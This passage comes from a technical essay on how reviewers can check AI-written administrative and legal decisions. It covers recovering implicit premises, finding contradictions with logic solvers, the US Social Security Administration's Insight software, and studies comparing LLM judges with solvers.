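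The final collection contains 3,175 arguments, with about eight premises each. GPT-5.2 classed 41% of those premises as implicit. The share was 38% in ordinary arguments written by language models and between 40% and 52% in the human-written sources. These were debate pieces and opinion columns, so the figures do not measure how much an AI adjudicator leaves out, but they suggest that machine-written arguments still leave many premises unstated.

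### Premises written to reach a known conclusion

When a reviewer asks a model for the premise that R4 lacks, the model already has the conclusion it must reach. Two experiments by Xuyao Feng (not the Feng who led the VeriCoT work) and Anthony Hunter show why this matters.

In the first, described in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) gave the model DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim. The model wrote one chain of reasoning from the premise to the claim and another to a neutral or contrary conclusion. The researchers translated the text into logic and used a solver to test whether the claim followed. Their program treats statements with similar wording as equivalent, which makes the test looser than strict entailment. This table gives the percentage of claims that the program found to follow, with 250 items in each setting.

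| Premises added | Short stories (ANLI) | Debate arguments (ARCT) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 27.6 |
| The correct premise from the dataset | 52.0 | 29.2 |
| One step by the model | 62.4 | 48.0 |
| Three steps by the model | 71.6 | 56.0 |

Adding the dataset's own correct premise hardly changed the result, but adding steps that DeepSeek wrote with access to the claim raised it substantially. On the stories, about half the claims passed the test without the missing premise. Passing probably depends more on wording that leads smoothly towards the claim than on having the right premise.

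The second experiment, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), used 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts. The program had to decide whether one statement supported the other, opposed it or did neither. Guessing would score about 33%. Accuracy rose from 42.6% with no added premises to 55.5% with four added steps. But the researchers told DeepSeek the correct relation when it generated the premises, so the improvement does not show that DeepSeek could have found the relation itself.

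One example is the argument that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. To connect the reason to the conclusion in one step, DeepSeek supplied "Odor is a negative environmental impact", which few people would dispute. Its longer version went from the smell to poor decomposition, then to harmful gases, polluted air, damage to health and inadequate waste management. The longer version takes more work to review because every link is a factual claim that someone would have to check.

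Candidates can also tie, as the three for R4 do. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) replaces the solver's yes-or-no answer with a score. The score is lower when making the conclusion true conflicts less with what the other statements appear to imply, and the program picks the candidate with the lower score. The full method, which considers several ways of linking the statements' meanings, raised accuracy on five tasks by 3 to 31 percentage points over a simpler version. The gain was only 0.5 to 6 points when ties earned half credit, so much of the improvement came from breaking ties. The score only ranks the candidates, so the chosen candidate may still be false.

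Because a model can easily produce plausible premises, a reviewer can make separate requests for premises that support the conclusion and premises that count against it. For R4, one request might produce "regular transfers between relatives are usually support" and the other "siblings often repay loans in instalments". If both sound reasonable, the reviewer cannot choose between them on plausibility and has to look for evidence about these particular payments.

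### Testing a recovered premise

Once a premise is written down, what to do with it depends on whether it is in the record, whether it is law, whether it is common knowledge, whether a party disputes it, and whether the outcome changes without it. Here are those five questions applied to four premises that the income ground of the allowance decision leaves out.

| Premise | In the record? | Law? | Common knowledge? | Disputed? | Does the outcome change without it? |
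|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 plus 60 is 440. | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The payslips cover the right weeks. | Check the dates | No | No | Not so far | Yes |
| The deposits are income. | Only the payments are | Look for a rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| The letter reached her. | Check for proof of delivery | A rule might presume it | No | Unknown | Only if R6 is needed to reject her account |

As with a harmless error, the reviewer can save time by first deleting the premise and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the remaining sound grounds, which do not include R5. A solver can help with this. Ryu and colleagues use one to remove premises that no proof of the conclusion relies on.

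A premise can be necessary to the outcome without its omission being serious. The outcome depends on the addition, for example, but the decision does not need to prove it. The payslip dates need a quick check against the file. The premise about the deposits decides the income ground and the applicant disputes it, so the authority has to make a finding on it and give reasons. A model's opinion that the premise is reasonable cannot replace that finding.

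It can be hard to tell whether a premise is law if the decision does not name the rule. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) studied 1,015 pairs of passages from French judgments and articles of the Civil Code. Two legal experts independently judged whether each passage applied the article without citing it. They agreed on only 66.6% of the pairs, and a third expert settled the rest. Many disagreements were about whether the court was applying a rule or just describing facts.

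The researchers deliberately chose difficult material, keeping only pairs in which OpenAI's o3 had judged that the passage applied the article. They had told o3 to answer no if in doubt, but the experts confirmed only 450 of the 1,015 pairs (44%). Nine of ten other models said yes more often than the experts did. One passage on consumer credit used a Civil Code phrase about written proof, although consumer credit has its own rules of proof. A model that recognises the phrase can easily supply the wrong law, so the reviewer should ask the adjudicator to name the provision.

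People also disagree about whether a text is missing anything. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had at least three annotators examine each of 1,482 political tweets for enthymemes. Agreement was 0.516 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators had to add enough for the conclusion to follow and name a recognised argument scheme that justified the addition. A reviewer could adopt the second requirement, which blocks the trivial repair. But tweets are argued much more loosely than legal decisions, so two reviewers of a decision may well agree more often.

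Common knowledge is the easiest of the five categories to abuse. Pastor and Oostdijk describe research on Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly did not object to contentious suggestions when a slogan only implied them, but did object when a pilot version stated them outright. A reviewer can check for this by writing the premise out in plain words and asking whether the losing party would accept it.

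A party's failure to dispute a premise is good evidence that they accept it only if they had the chance to object. The allowance applicant said that the deposits repaid a loan, so her objection is on file. But she may never have known that the authority would treat an unanswered letter as a sign of dishonesty. If she didn't know, her failure to dispute that premise is not evidence that she accepts it.

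## How are contradictions found in a long decision?

Testing a step with a solver, or looking for the premise it lacks, is useful only once the reviewer has dealt with any contradictions, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. Logicians call this explosion. In classical logic, which most solvers use, it takes only four steps. In the allowance decision, R1's dates make the applicant resident for thirteen months and R5 denies that she had been resident for 12, which is enough to prove that she wins:

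1. She had been resident for 12 months. This follows from R1.
2. So either she had been resident for 12 months or the authority must pay her. An "or" statement is true if either part is true.
3. She had not been resident for 12 months. This is R5.
4. So the authority must pay her, because step 3 rules out the other half of step 2.

Putting "refuse" in place of "pay" gives an equally valid proof that she loses.

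This argument would persuade nobody who saw it written out, but a solver reports only that the conclusion follows, just as it would for a good proof. The reviewer can avoid being misled by having the solver check the premises alone for contradictions before testing any conclusion.

Some logicians prefer paraconsistent logics, which block explosion, often by rejecting the inference from steps 2 and 3 to step 4. A reviewer could use one to keep working on a contradictory text, but the authority would still have to decide how long the applicant had been resident.

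A contradiction can also be a harmless error. To check whether it is, the reviewer can remove each conflicting statement in turn and see whether the outcome still follows every time. The refusal fails this test because, without R5, it depends on the unproved premise about the brother's deposits.

### Narrowing a contradiction down

If a solver reports only that 200 statements are inconsistent, the reviewer still has to search all 200. A more useful result is a minimal inconsistent set, a group of statements that cannot all be true together, though the rest could be if any one were removed.

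A program can find such a set by leaving out one statement at a time. If the rest are still inconsistent, the conflict doesn't need that statement, and the program discards it. If the rest become consistent, the program puts the statement back. Here is the procedure for the allowance decision, with the calendar and the meaning of "resident" taken as fixed:

| Statement left out | Are the remaining statements consistent? | What the program does |
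|---|---|---|
| R1: the dates | Yes | Puts it back |
| R2: wages of 380 | No | Discards it |
| R3: deposits of 60 | No | Discards it |
| R4: income of 440 | No | Discards it |
| R5: not resident for 12 months | Yes | Puts it back |
| R6: the unanswered letter | No | Discards it |

Only R1 and R5 remain. The program needs one query per statement, or 200 queries for a decision with 200 statements. Many solvers can shorten the work by first returning an "unsatisfiable core", a smaller group of statements that still contains the contradiction but may include some that play no part in it.

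The reviewer can then compare the two sentences with the original text, because the conflict may come from the translation. If the decision used "resident" in two senses and the translator gave both the same symbol, the formulas would conflict even though the sentences did not.

One pass finds only one minimal set, but there may be others. Suppose another paragraph stated that the applicant had lived in the area for over a year when she applied. That statement would also conflict with R5, but a single pass would report only one of the two conflicts. The reviewer should rerun the check after each correction until the solver finds the whole text consistent.

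R5 would then appear in both conflicts, which gives some reason to suspect it. But the other two statements might both come from the same mistaken form, so counting them doesn't settle which is true.

### Conflicts among three or more statements

A reviewer without a solver might compare the statements two at a time. A decision with 200 statements has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, which is a lot for a person but manageable for a language model. But even a perfect comparison of every pair would miss contradictions that only appear when three or more statements are taken together.

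*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three points on a line: A is to the left of B, B is to the left of C, and C is between A and B. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. The same is true of "nobody with an income of 400 or more qualifies", "her income is 440" and "she qualifies". Checking every group of three among 200 statements would take 1,313,400 comparisons, and a conflict might appear only among four or more statements. A solver avoids this problem because it tests all the formulas together.

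Conflicts about the order of events are easier to find. Suppose a construction award states that the roofers finished before the electricians started, that the electricians started before the inspection and, ten pages later, that the inspection took place before the roofers finished. If a program draws an arrow from each earlier event to the later one, the three arrows form a loop, which is impossible in a real sequence of events. Lin and colleagues use this method to measure inconsistency in language models' answers. A program can find a loop quickly even among thousands of events. Finding the fewest arrows to remove so that no loops remain is much harder, so Lin and colleagues approximate it. A reviewer needs only the loop, because they have to use the evidence to decide which statement is wrong.

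Grouping statements by subject also saves work. If the 200 statements fall into 20 subjects of ten statements each, only 900 pairs share a subject. But some serious conflicts are between statements on different subjects. In Hortansia Lothridge's disability case, the finding about her concentration was in one part of the decision and the jobs she could supposedly do were in another.

### Statements that only seem to conflict

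Decisions contain many statements that seem to contradict each other but don't. A checker has to recognise these statements, or its false alarms will make the real contradictions hard to find.

| Statements | Why both can stand | What the formula must record |
|---|---|---|
| "The deposits are income." "Even if they repay a loan, she had not been resident for 12 months." | The second is a finding in the alternative, which supposes the loan for the sake of argument. | The "if" |
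| "She earned 380 a week in March." "She earned 450 a week in May." | They concern different dates. | The date |
| "Nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that she lied." "She probably lied." | They apply different standards of proof. | The standard |
| "The applicant says the deposits repay a loan." "The deposits do not repay a loan." | The first reports a party's submission, which the decision then rejects. | Who made the statement |

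A translator that drops any of these details creates a contradiction that the decision doesn't contain. Turning "not proved" into "false" is an especially easy mistake because the two often have the same practical result.

Findings in the alternative need a further check. Suppose the rules also set a savings limit. The authority reasons that the deposits are income, but that if they are loan repayments, the money she lent counts as savings above the limit. Refusal follows whether or not there was a loan, provided each ground is good by itself. But the authority could not also penalise her for hiding both the income and the loan, because it would be treating the deposits as both repaying a loan and not repaying one.

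A reviewer can also be too forgiving and accept an explanation that neither the text nor the case file supports. The reviewer might reconcile R5 with R1 by supposing that R5 concerns an earlier date, but R5 refers to the time "when she applied". Or the reviewer might suppose that the authority excluded long absences from her period of residence. That could be true, but the decision mentions no absences, so the authority would have to establish it.

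### Insight: software that checks disability decisions

Since 2017, the US Social Security Administration has used a program called Insight to check its disability decisions for inconsistencies and alert staff to possible errors. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022), Kurt Glaze, a lawyer at the agency with an interest in computer science, proposed the program in 2015, and the agency later spent millions of dollars turning the prototype into a system for thousands of users.

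Insight checks for about 30 kinds of problem, which are mainly internal inconsistencies and departures from agency policy. It works in three stages:

1. It extracts the findings and the reasons for them from the text of the decision.
2. It retrieves facts about the claimant, such as date of birth and claim history, from the agency's case system.
3. It applies fixed rules and machine-learning models to the combined information and flags possible problems.

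Insight can use the case data to run checks that would be impossible from the text alone. For example, if a decision cites a regulation for claimants of a certain age, Insight can compare that age with the claimant's date of birth.

The software depends on the rigid form of these decisions. The law requires administrative law judges (ALJs) to answer up to five questions in order:

1. Is the claimant already doing substantial paid work? If so, the claim fails.
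2. Does the claimant have a severe impairment that has lasted, or will last, long enough? If not, the claim fails.
3. Is the impairment as serious as one on the agency's list? If so, the claim succeeds.
4. Can the claimant still do their previous work? If so, the claim fails.
5. Can the claimant do other work? If so, the claim fails. If not, it succeeds.

Staff write the decisions in templates that mark each step, so the program can locate each answer and determine what should follow from it. For instance, a decision that found no severe impairment at step 2 would contradict itself if it awarded benefits at step 5. The agency had also spent years clarifying its policies and recording why appeal bodies sent cases back, which gave the developers a record of common errors.

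Insight needs only particular findings from predictable places in a decision, so it avoids much of the difficulty of translating the whole decision into logic. However, it can find only the kinds of problem its developers anticipated. An operator of an AI adjudicator could get the same benefit with little effort by requiring the system to write every decision in a fixed form, with each finding in a labelled field.

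### Did Insight improve the decisions?

The main public evidence is a 2019 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*. It reports two internal studies from the agency's appeals office, where analysts review administrative law judges' decisions and recommend what the appeals judges should do. The larger study covered about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which every analyst could use Insight.

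| Measure | Insight users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the analyst recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases an appeals judge or officer returned to the analyst for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Users also took 4.7 fewer days per case. The smaller study examined two of Insight's flags and found that more than 86% of their alerts were correct. This measure, called precision, does not count the errors that Insight missed.

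The comparison doesn't establish that the software caused the differences, because use was voluntary and analysts chose Insight 55% to 60% of the time. More careful analysts may have been more willing to use it. The cases may have differed too, because Insight did not work on dismissals or partly favourable decisions. We also don't know whether all the additional errors that users recorded were real. Randomly assigning cases to analysts with and without Insight would have dealt with most of these doubts.

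Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy have been limited, but they conclude that its release has proved that AI working with staff can significantly outperform people alone. The published figures don't support a conclusion that strong, and Glaze created the software.

There is less evidence from the hearing offices, where staff use Insight on drafts before the ALJ issues them. They ran it 6,636 times between April and August 2018, but the agency did not compare users with non-users or track whether fewer cases came back from appeal. The auditors therefore could not determine whether Insight had improved the decisions. By then, the agency had spent over $3.4 million on the program.

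The hearing offices first made Insight compulsory for fully favourable decisions, and planned to extend the requirement to refusals later. A claimant who wins has little reason to appeal, so a check may be the only chance to find an error in a favourable decision. But a contradiction does more harm when it causes a claim to fail.

The auditors also surveyed staff. Of the 274 respondents who had used Insight, 219 (80%) considered its descriptions of potential errors accurate and 203 (74%) found the flags useful. The written comments were more critical:

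- 71 users mentioned inaccurate information or flags that needed improvement.
- 49 said the flags were not material to their review.
- 34 said the program added nothing to their review.

One user found several legal errors that Insight had not flagged in a decision. Another pointed out that most of the feedback arrived after the writer had finished the draft, so acting on it meant rewriting. This may explain why only 7 of the 70 users in hearing offices said Insight made them faster, while 16 said it made them slower. In the appeals office, 75 of 204 said it made them faster and 15 said it made them slower.

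Any contradiction checker would probably draw the same complaint about immaterial flags, unless it also tested whether each contradiction affects the outcome.

The agency's policy office had not reviewed the flags when the auditors reported, so some flags might have misstated policy. The auditors recommended that the office review them and that the agency properly measure whether Insight was meeting its goals, and the agency agreed.

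The Social Security Administration (2024) says in an inventory of its AI systems that Insight gives "real-time alerts" so that staff can fix problems before a case moves on. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), the agency uses Insight at both the hearing and appeal levels. The agency also told the academy's task force that it might use generative AI to help write disability decisions.

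That would change the errors Insight has to catch. Glaze and colleagues report that nearly all the errors the appeals office found were inadvertent, and probably came from shortcuts that busy staff had developed. A language model could make different mistakes, such as stating an invented finding in the right field. The agency would need to retest the existing flags on AI-written drafts.

### How well do language models detect contradictions?

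A language model can read a decision without a template or a translation into logic. Lin and colleagues tested whether models notice contradictory information by describing the relative positions of imaginary places so that no map could match all the descriptions. They asked the model either to work out where one place lay relative to another or to report that the descriptions were inconsistent.

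They also tested the models on consistent maps. In one version, the models received coordinates for every place, and in another, only a chain of relations, such as how far the second place was from the first and the third from the second. The error figures below are for east-west positions.

| Model | Reported the contradiction | Errors with coordinates | Errors with a chain of relations |
|---|---|---|---|
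| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 51% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0% | 27% |
| o1-mini | 91% | 1% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's o4-mini missed only four of the 380 contradictory examples. Like o1-mini and unlike GPT-4o, it is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, but it missed about two in five. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so the low scores are out of date.

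The high scores also call for caution, because the test was easier than reading a decision. The instructions included a warning that the information might be inconsistent, and every statement was short and had the same form. In a decision, the conflicting statements may be thirty pages apart and use different words. All the test examples may also have come from a single contradictory map, since 20 places form exactly 380 ordered pairs, and that would make the test narrower than it looks.

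More importantly, every map in the detection test was contradictory, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. For a long decision, the false alarm rate matters at least as much as the detection rate. Suppose a checker finds every real contradiction but wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs. A 200-statement decision has 19,900 pairs of statements, so the checker would raise about 199 false alarms. If the decision contained two real contradictions, only about one flag in 100 would be right.

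The results with consistent maps suggest that contradictions in a legal decision would be easier to find if it gave calendar dates. GPT-4o made no mistakes when it had coordinates, but got most positions wrong when it had to combine a chain of relations. Calendar dates are the equivalent of coordinates in a decision. When a decision uses phrases like "two weeks after the inspection" and "the month before she moved" instead, the reader has to work out each date from another. An AI adjudicator could be required to give the actual date every time, and to take it from a single chronology based on the case file.

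A shared chronology would also help prevent contradictions. Lin and colleagues asked models which of two historical figures was born first, for every pair in a group of 20, using only what they had learned in training. Even o4-mini gave answers that fit no single order of births. An AI adjudicator that answers each question in a claim separately could contradict itself in the same way.

An operator can test how well a checker works on the operator's own kind of decision by planting contradictions. Staff would take past decisions that experts had found consistent and change a date, an amount or a finding in half of them. The unchanged half should include decisions with findings in the alternative and rejected submissions, since these are likely to cause false alarms. Some planted contradictions should appear only when three statements are read together, because a checker that compares only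 pairs will miss them.

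## How reliably do language models spot a step that does not follow?

The easiest way to check a step is to ask a language model whether it holds. The model will return a verdict even on sentences about credibility or reasonableness, which a solver can only take as premises. For the allowance decision, a reviewer could paste in R2 and R3 (the payslips and the brother's deposits) and ask whether they establish that the applicant's income is 440. The answer's reliability depends partly on what the reviewer shows the model and how the question is worded.

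### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to show the model the whole text and ask for one verdict. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) does this by giving the model two explanations of the same answer and asking which justifies it better. The model has to consider whether the premises are grounded, whether each inference follows and whether there are unexplained jumps. A reviewer can't tell from one verdict on a long decision where the fault is.

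With other prompts, the model judges each step. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), the model marks every step of a mathematical or clinical text as correct or incorrect. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a problem, the steps so far and one new step, and the model must label the new step valid, invalid or a "minor issue". The "minor issue" label would suit a misdated letter, but it also covers small omissions, so a model could easily apply it to the missing premise about the deposits.

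In a stricter version, the reviewer gives the model only the step and the statements it cites. A model given the whole allowance decision may accept R4 because R6 has already dismissed the applicant's explanation. If it is given only R2, R3 and the definition of income, it can't rely on R6. But this requires a decision that cites its premises. If the reviewer has to choose them and leaves one out, a sound step will look faulty.

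Developers can also train a model to score steps, using examples labelled good or bad. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, describe a 2025 project of this type on Hong Kong court cases, for which legal experts designed a list of reasoning errors. A trained scorer can be small and need little computing power. It also learns any mistakes in its labels, which matters if another language model supplied them.

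Whichever method the reviewer uses, the prompt has to define what counts as a fault. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), whose instructions were written for mathematical proofs, has the model flag a gap only if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. For a legal decision, the second condition could become "could not fill it without deciding something the parties dispute". The model would then be expected to flag R4 but not a missing sum.

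### LLM judges against a solver

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with a solver, Prover9, on proofs that language models had written for logic puzzles. It measured how often each checker agreed with the labels of four graduate students, all co-authors with a background in formal logic. Prover9 worked from a language model's translations and used only the premises that each step cited.

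| Checker | Steps judged correctly | Whole proofs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, with extended reasoning | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Solver, with Gemini 2.5 Flash translating | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Solver, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The first and last rows both use DeepSeek. It misjudged nearly a quarter of the steps when it judged them directly, but the error rate was about 1% when it only translated them for Prover9 to check. The judges also had the advantage of reference proofs, which the solver did not receive.

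However, the puzzles were well suited to the solver. Wu and colleagues generated each one as a set of formulas and then had DeepSeek turn the formulas into English, so every sentence was certain to have an exact translation into logic. The prompt for translating the sentences back into logic included examples of formulas paired with their English. Having written the English may also have helped DeepSeek translate it back. People don't write benefit decisions from formulas, and the translation failures on real contracts show how much harder ordinary legal text is to translate.

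### A judge that supplies the missing rule

One mistake by the LLM judges in LogicGraph is relevant to reviewing decisions. A puzzle contained a rule that if "operational" and "dispensers" were both true, then "controlled" was true. A language model's proof cited the two facts and concluded "controlled" without citing the rule. The two facts don't entail "controlled" without the rule, so the solver rejected the step, but the LLM judges all passed it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to gap-filling, in which the judge supplies what the step lacks, from the surrounding text or from its training, and then approves the repaired version.

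In that puzzle, the rule did exist, so the conclusion was true and only the citation was wrong. Supplying a missing premise does more damage in the allowance decision. A judge that supplies "regular deposits are income" would pass R4, even though the file doesn't contain that premise and the applicant disputes it.

LLM judges also reject valid steps. In another proof, a step concluded that there was no infection because one of two things was true and each of them ruled out infection. This step is valid but combines several premises, and DeepSeek judged it invalid. When DeepSeek translated the same step for the solver, the solver accepted it.

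*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested gap-filling by deleting a required step from worked solutions to arithmetic problems. Four small models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, judged whether the answer followed. They accepted between 78% and 99% of the damaged solutions. Madiraju points out that this can be defensible, because a reader can often work out the missing step and the models were not asked whether every step was shown. The largest model did better with invented facts, flagging 29% of the solutions that contained one, compared with 5% of those with a deleted step and 2% of the undamaged ones. Noticing a deleted step is harder because the model has to work out what the solution should have contained.

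A related experiment suggests why a bad premise can escape attention. Madiraju gave models problems that lacked a fact needed for the answer, then added an unsupported statement to the question. One model replied that it could not work out the total in dollars without financial information when the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", but it multiplied 3 by 14 and answered 42 when the question began by stating that Jones sold each item for $3. Across the four models, responses pointed out the missing information 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the unsupported statement could be used to calculate an answer. Madiraju acknowledges that accepting what a questioner says is often reasonable. But a sentence such as "the deposits, being income, bring her to 440" also contains a premise that a judge could use without questioning it, so the reviewer should ask separately where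 each premise comes from.

### A dataset of labelled steps

The LogicGraph results seem to conflict with an earlier study, *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025), which found that language models outperformed symbolic methods. The researchers assembled 1,409 chains of reasoning with 5,194 steps, and labelled each step for whether it was valid and whether its premises were grounded. Some chains were artificial, and the researchers had altered them by negating a statement, inserting an irrelevant one or removing a premise. Language models had written others, which contained the models' own mistakes.

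The researchers also built a checker called VANESSA. It uses fixed grammatical patterns to find words like "and", "or" and "if", and leaves the simple statements between them whole. A language model then judges how pairs of those statements relate, such as whether "the game was selected into the Top List" entails "the game is in the Top List". A solver works out what follows, using rules slightly weaker than those of classical logic to block explosion. In a fully symbolic mode, VANESSA uses no language model and treats two statements as equivalent only if their wording is identical.

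The table below covers 606 steps that Meta's Llama 3 wrote for the logic problems in FOLIO, which are written in fairly natural English. About 200 were invalid. The last column is calculated from the researchers' counts of wrongly approved steps.

| Checker | Valid steps passed | Invalid steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, asked directly | 89% | about 63% |
| DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment | 62% | about 38% |
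| LINC: Llama 3 8B translates, a prover checks | 55% | about 16% |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 8B | 64% | about 31% |
| VANESSA, fully symbolic | 26% | under 2% |

When asked directly, Llama 3 approved most steps, whether good or bad. The fully symbolic version almost never approved a bad step, but it rejected three-quarters of the good ones because their wording varied. These language models are small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but every checker faces a trade-off between missing faults and raising false alarms.

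One of VANESSA's mistakes was to accept this argument: all professional tennis players are athletes, Novak Djokovic is an athlete, so Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since most athletes do not play tennis. VANESSA accepted it because the language model classified "Djokovic is an athlete" as entailing "Djokovic is a professional tennis player", probably because it had learned in training that he is one.

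Replacing real names with invented ones may not solve this. One group of chains in the dataset uses made-up words throughout, as in "every gorpus is a zumpus". Llama 3 still accepted roughly two-thirds of the invalid steps in the chains that Llama 2 wrote with these words, although it could not have had any prior knowledge of what they described.

### The 2026 version of VANESSA

*Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2026) adapted VANESSA to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. The program treats the passage as premises and the question as a conclusion. It answers "yes" if it can prove the conclusion, "no" if it can prove the opposite, and "unknown" otherwise. On the made-up-word problems, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 69% for the best result from a language model working without a solver. On FOLIO, it was right 50% of the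 time, compared with 64%.

VANESSA's proof is more useful to a reviewer than the score. In one example, a passage states that anyone who likes bread likes chocolate or cheese, that anyone who likes eating tomatoes hates the idea of cheese, and that Lisa is a "tomato lover" and a fan of bread. VANESSA proves in 14 lines that Lisa is fond of chocolate. It marks the four lines that depend on a language model's judgement about wording, such as that a tomato lover is someone who likes eating tomatoes. A reviewer can check those four without redoing the logic. In the allowance decision, "a deposit is income" would be one of the marked lines, which would show the reviewer the disputed point.

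### Why the studies rank the methods differently

The two studies disagree partly over what "symbolic" means. The symbolic methods that did badly in the 2025 study parse sentences by fixed patterns. Sadeddine and Suchanek rated LINC, in which a language model translates sentences into logic and a prover checks them, the best method overall for testing whether steps follow. LINC works much like the solver in LogicGraph, so the two studies agree about this kind of method.

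Results also differed with the kind of text. LINC worked well on artificial puzzles, but its translations failed to run for 24% to 30% of the steps in FOLIO and about 45% of those in EntailmentBank, a collection of science arguments that express the same idea in different words. The researchers counted each failure as a rejection, so LINC accepted only about a quarter of EntailmentBank's valid steps. DeBERTa, which needs no translation, did best on EntailmentBank.

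*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) reports the same reversal within one experiment. The researchers checked language models' answers to two sets of real questions, first by asking GPT-4o for a verdict and then by having it translate the reasoning for a solver.

| Questions | GPT-4o as judge | Solver, all answers | Solver, when the translation ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA: often abstract or ambiguous | 79.2% | 59.2% | 82.6% |
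| MuSiQue: concrete facts about people and places | 55.0% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

The solver scored low on StrategyQA mostly because translations would not run. When they ran, the solver's verdicts were at least as accurate as GPT-4o's, although those translations may have been of easier items. With only 120 answers in each set, the exact figures are uncertain, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

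A single decision can contain both kinds of material. R5, about how long the applicant had been resident, resembles the concrete questions and should go to a solver. R6, about her credibility, resembles the ambiguous ones, and a solver would not help with it. Hu and colleagues divide the work similarly in LogicTrack.

### Tests on legal decisions

*AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from China, is the nearest test to reviewing real decisions. It used criminal judgments from a public court database, some altered to introduce errors such as the wrong charge, a sentence outside the legal limits or a fine set without regard to the amount of money involved. Fourteen language models had to detect whether each judgment contained an error. Their accuracy ranged from 26% to 92%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 86%. The two models built for law came last, at 48% and 26%.

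Correcting an error was harder than finding it. GPT-5.1 produced the right correction in 51% of cases, and the best model, Qwen3-Max, in 74%. Many of the planted errors also conflicted with the criminal code, so a model could find them by comparing the sentence with the statute, without following the court's reasoning. The judgments were also short, with reasoning that averaged under 300 Chinese characters. An 86% score here is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would follow an argument through a long construction award.

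Raina and colleagues tested more recent models on harder reasoning. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression and had it write an assessment. The Court decides these cases in four steps. It asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The last step includes weighing the restriction against its purpose (proportionality). Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated how comprehensively GPT-5.4 had handled each step compared with the Court's own judgment.

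On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the LLM judges scored 0.41 with each other and the students scored 0.09. Each LLM judge's ratings correlated weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The students found the proportionality step the weakest, but the LLM judges often gave lower ratings to the step about legitimate aims, and Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges overrated proportionality. GPT-5.4 missed a practical point in one case, where the Court accepted a Turkish prison's refusal to hand over internet printouts because checking large numbers of them for hidden messages would overburden the staff.

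The students gave nearly everything a 4 or 5 and were within one point of each other 87% of the time. When ratings bunch together like this, chance alone produces a lot of agreement, so the corrected score falls close to zero. Low agreement among the students also limits how well any judge can match them. By a rough calculation, if 0.09 measures the reliability of one student's ratings, even a perfect judge would correlate only about 0.5 with the average of three. The LLM judges fell short of that, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the raw numbers. They were also rating thoroughness, and a thorough assessment can still contain a step that does not follow.

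GPT-5.4 made that kind of mistake in the prison case. It wrote that the facts "strongly" supported finding the interference unlawful, which would have decided the case for the prisoner, but then went on to the next step as if the question were still open.

The experiment's own instructions also contain a faulty step. As printed in the paper, the expert-written guidance for the last step reverses the rule by telling GPT-5.4 to predict a violation if the restriction was necessary and no violation if it was not. GPT-5.4's predictions under this guidance still matched the Court in 77% of cases, the same as with guidance it had drawn from the Court's official handbook. If the researchers used the printed wording, GPT-5.4 must mostly have applied the rule the expert meant. Correcting a reversed rule is helpful in an assistant, but an LLM judge that did so would approve a decision that states the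 law backwards.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 as a judge. GPT-6 turned tax forms into working programs so accurately that the strongest current models probably make far fewer errors on clearly stated steps than the 13% to 23% in LogicGraph. An operator would have to test whether they are as much better at noticing an omission in a legal argument.

### Why most flags can be false

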